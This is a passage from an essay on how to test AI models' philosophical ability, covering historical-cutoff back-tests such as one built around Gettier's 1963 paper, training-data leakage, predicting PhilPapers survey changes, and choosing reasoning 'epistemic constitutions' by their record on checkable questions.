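Gettier's 1963 paper is an obvious test case. Developers could train a model only on text published by 1962 and ask it for the strongest objection to defining knowledge as justified true belief. But the question itself suggests that the definition has a serious flaw. A fairer test would use, say, 20 claims that philosophers took seriously in 1962, 10 of which later met an objection that most specialists accept. The model would have to object to all 20 and rate how damaging each objection is. A model that rated every objection as fatal would then do badly, even if one of its objections was Gettier's.

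The main danger is leakage, where later material gets into the training data. A scanned copy of an old book may have a modern introduction, and a file dated 1950 may contain a revised edition from 1980. Evaluators can look for leaks by asking the model about events after the cutoff. A model that can name the first person to walk on the moon was trained on something written after 1962. Passing this check doesn't rule out leaks, because one page about Gettier would spoil the test without helping the model answer those questions. Removing all doubtful text makes leaks less likely but leaves less training data, and a model weakened by this could fail for reasons unrelated to its method of doing philosophy.

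A recent cutoff mostly avoids this trade-off. If a current model's training ended in the spring, an evaluator could test it on arguments that philosophers published that autumn. Some leakage remains because philosophers circulate drafts and give talks long before they publish. The bigger obstacle is that nobody yet knows which of the new arguments matter. Gettier's importance was clear within a few years, but most papers never have a comparable effect.

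Evaluators could instead ask the model to predict changes in opinion, such as those between the 2009 and 2020 surveys. They would need to use the survey's longitudinal comparison because, according to PhilPapers, the two sets of headline results cover different populations. This test would be weak because opinion changes slowly. At comparable departments, no answer's relative strength changed by more than 7.5 points in eleven years, so a model that always predicted no change would look quite accurate.

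Scoring only the direction of change avoids rewarding that strategy, but the survey has just 30 repeated questions. To show at the usual 5 percent level that it beats chance, a model would need at least 20 correct predictions out of 30. Even a model with an impressive underlying accuracy of 65 percent would get that many only about half the time. Waiting another decade would add one more set of results.

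A model can also predict opinion by recognizing intellectual trends. It could foresee that younger philosophers would be more open to non-classical logic without having any idea whether they were right. Anticipating an argument is better evidence of philosophical ability, because the model has to produce something that experts later found valuable. But a back-test misses good objections that philosophers have never thought of. To find those, the evaluator could mix the model's unmatched objections with historical ones of similar length and have philosophers grade them all without knowing which are which.

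### Choosing methods by their record

Carl Shulman also proposes relying on past performance, by trusting whichever set of reasoning rules does best on checkable questions. Bentham's Bulldog calls each such set an "epistemic constitution". Constitutions might differ in whether they favor intuitions about particular cases or general principles, in how much weight they give simplicity over fit with the data, or in how they extend lessons from observation to questions that observation can't settle. Developers could test AIs with different constitutions on mathematics, physical science and forecasting.

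This approach is attractive because philosophers' opinions don't affect the scoring. If the AI that forecasts best and proves the most theorems recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, it won't lose points because 39 percent of philosophers prefer two. This AI could also have fewer of the biases that distort human intuitions, such as our tendency to neglect the scale of a problem because we can't picture it.

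The obvious objection is that science and ethics may need different methods, since science might mostly require simple theories that fit the data, and ethics the right starting intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the proposal still gets us about as close to the right answers as we can get, and suggests combining the views of several high-scoring AIs so that one constitution's quirks have less influence.

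A reader of the piece on Forethought's site objected that if we know of relevant differences between checkable and uncheckable questions, we should adjust for them instead of extrapolating. Bentham's Bulldog agreed to add a test on philosophical questions whose answers we are already confident about. The reader replied that we should also ask whether an AI's rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves, and that somebody must first decide which philosophical answers to label as right. Both additions require human philosophical judgment, which the proposal was supposed to make less necessary.

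Developers could partly test whether good methods carry over from one subject to another. They might rank ten constitutions by performance in mathematics, then in forecasting, then in history. If the same constitutions ranked highest in such different subjects, it would be more reasonable to expect them to do well in philosophy too. If the constitution that did best in mathematics were mediocre at forecasting, success in either subject would give little reason to trust a constitution about ethics.

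Even a perfect correlation would not settle some philosophical disputes, because the competing methods give the same results on every checkable question. Suppose two AIs differ only in that one follows causal decision theory, and so recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, while the other follows evidential decision theory and recommends taking one. They would make the same forecasts of how often the predictor will be right and how much money the average one-boxer will win, and they would get the same scores in mathematics and physics.
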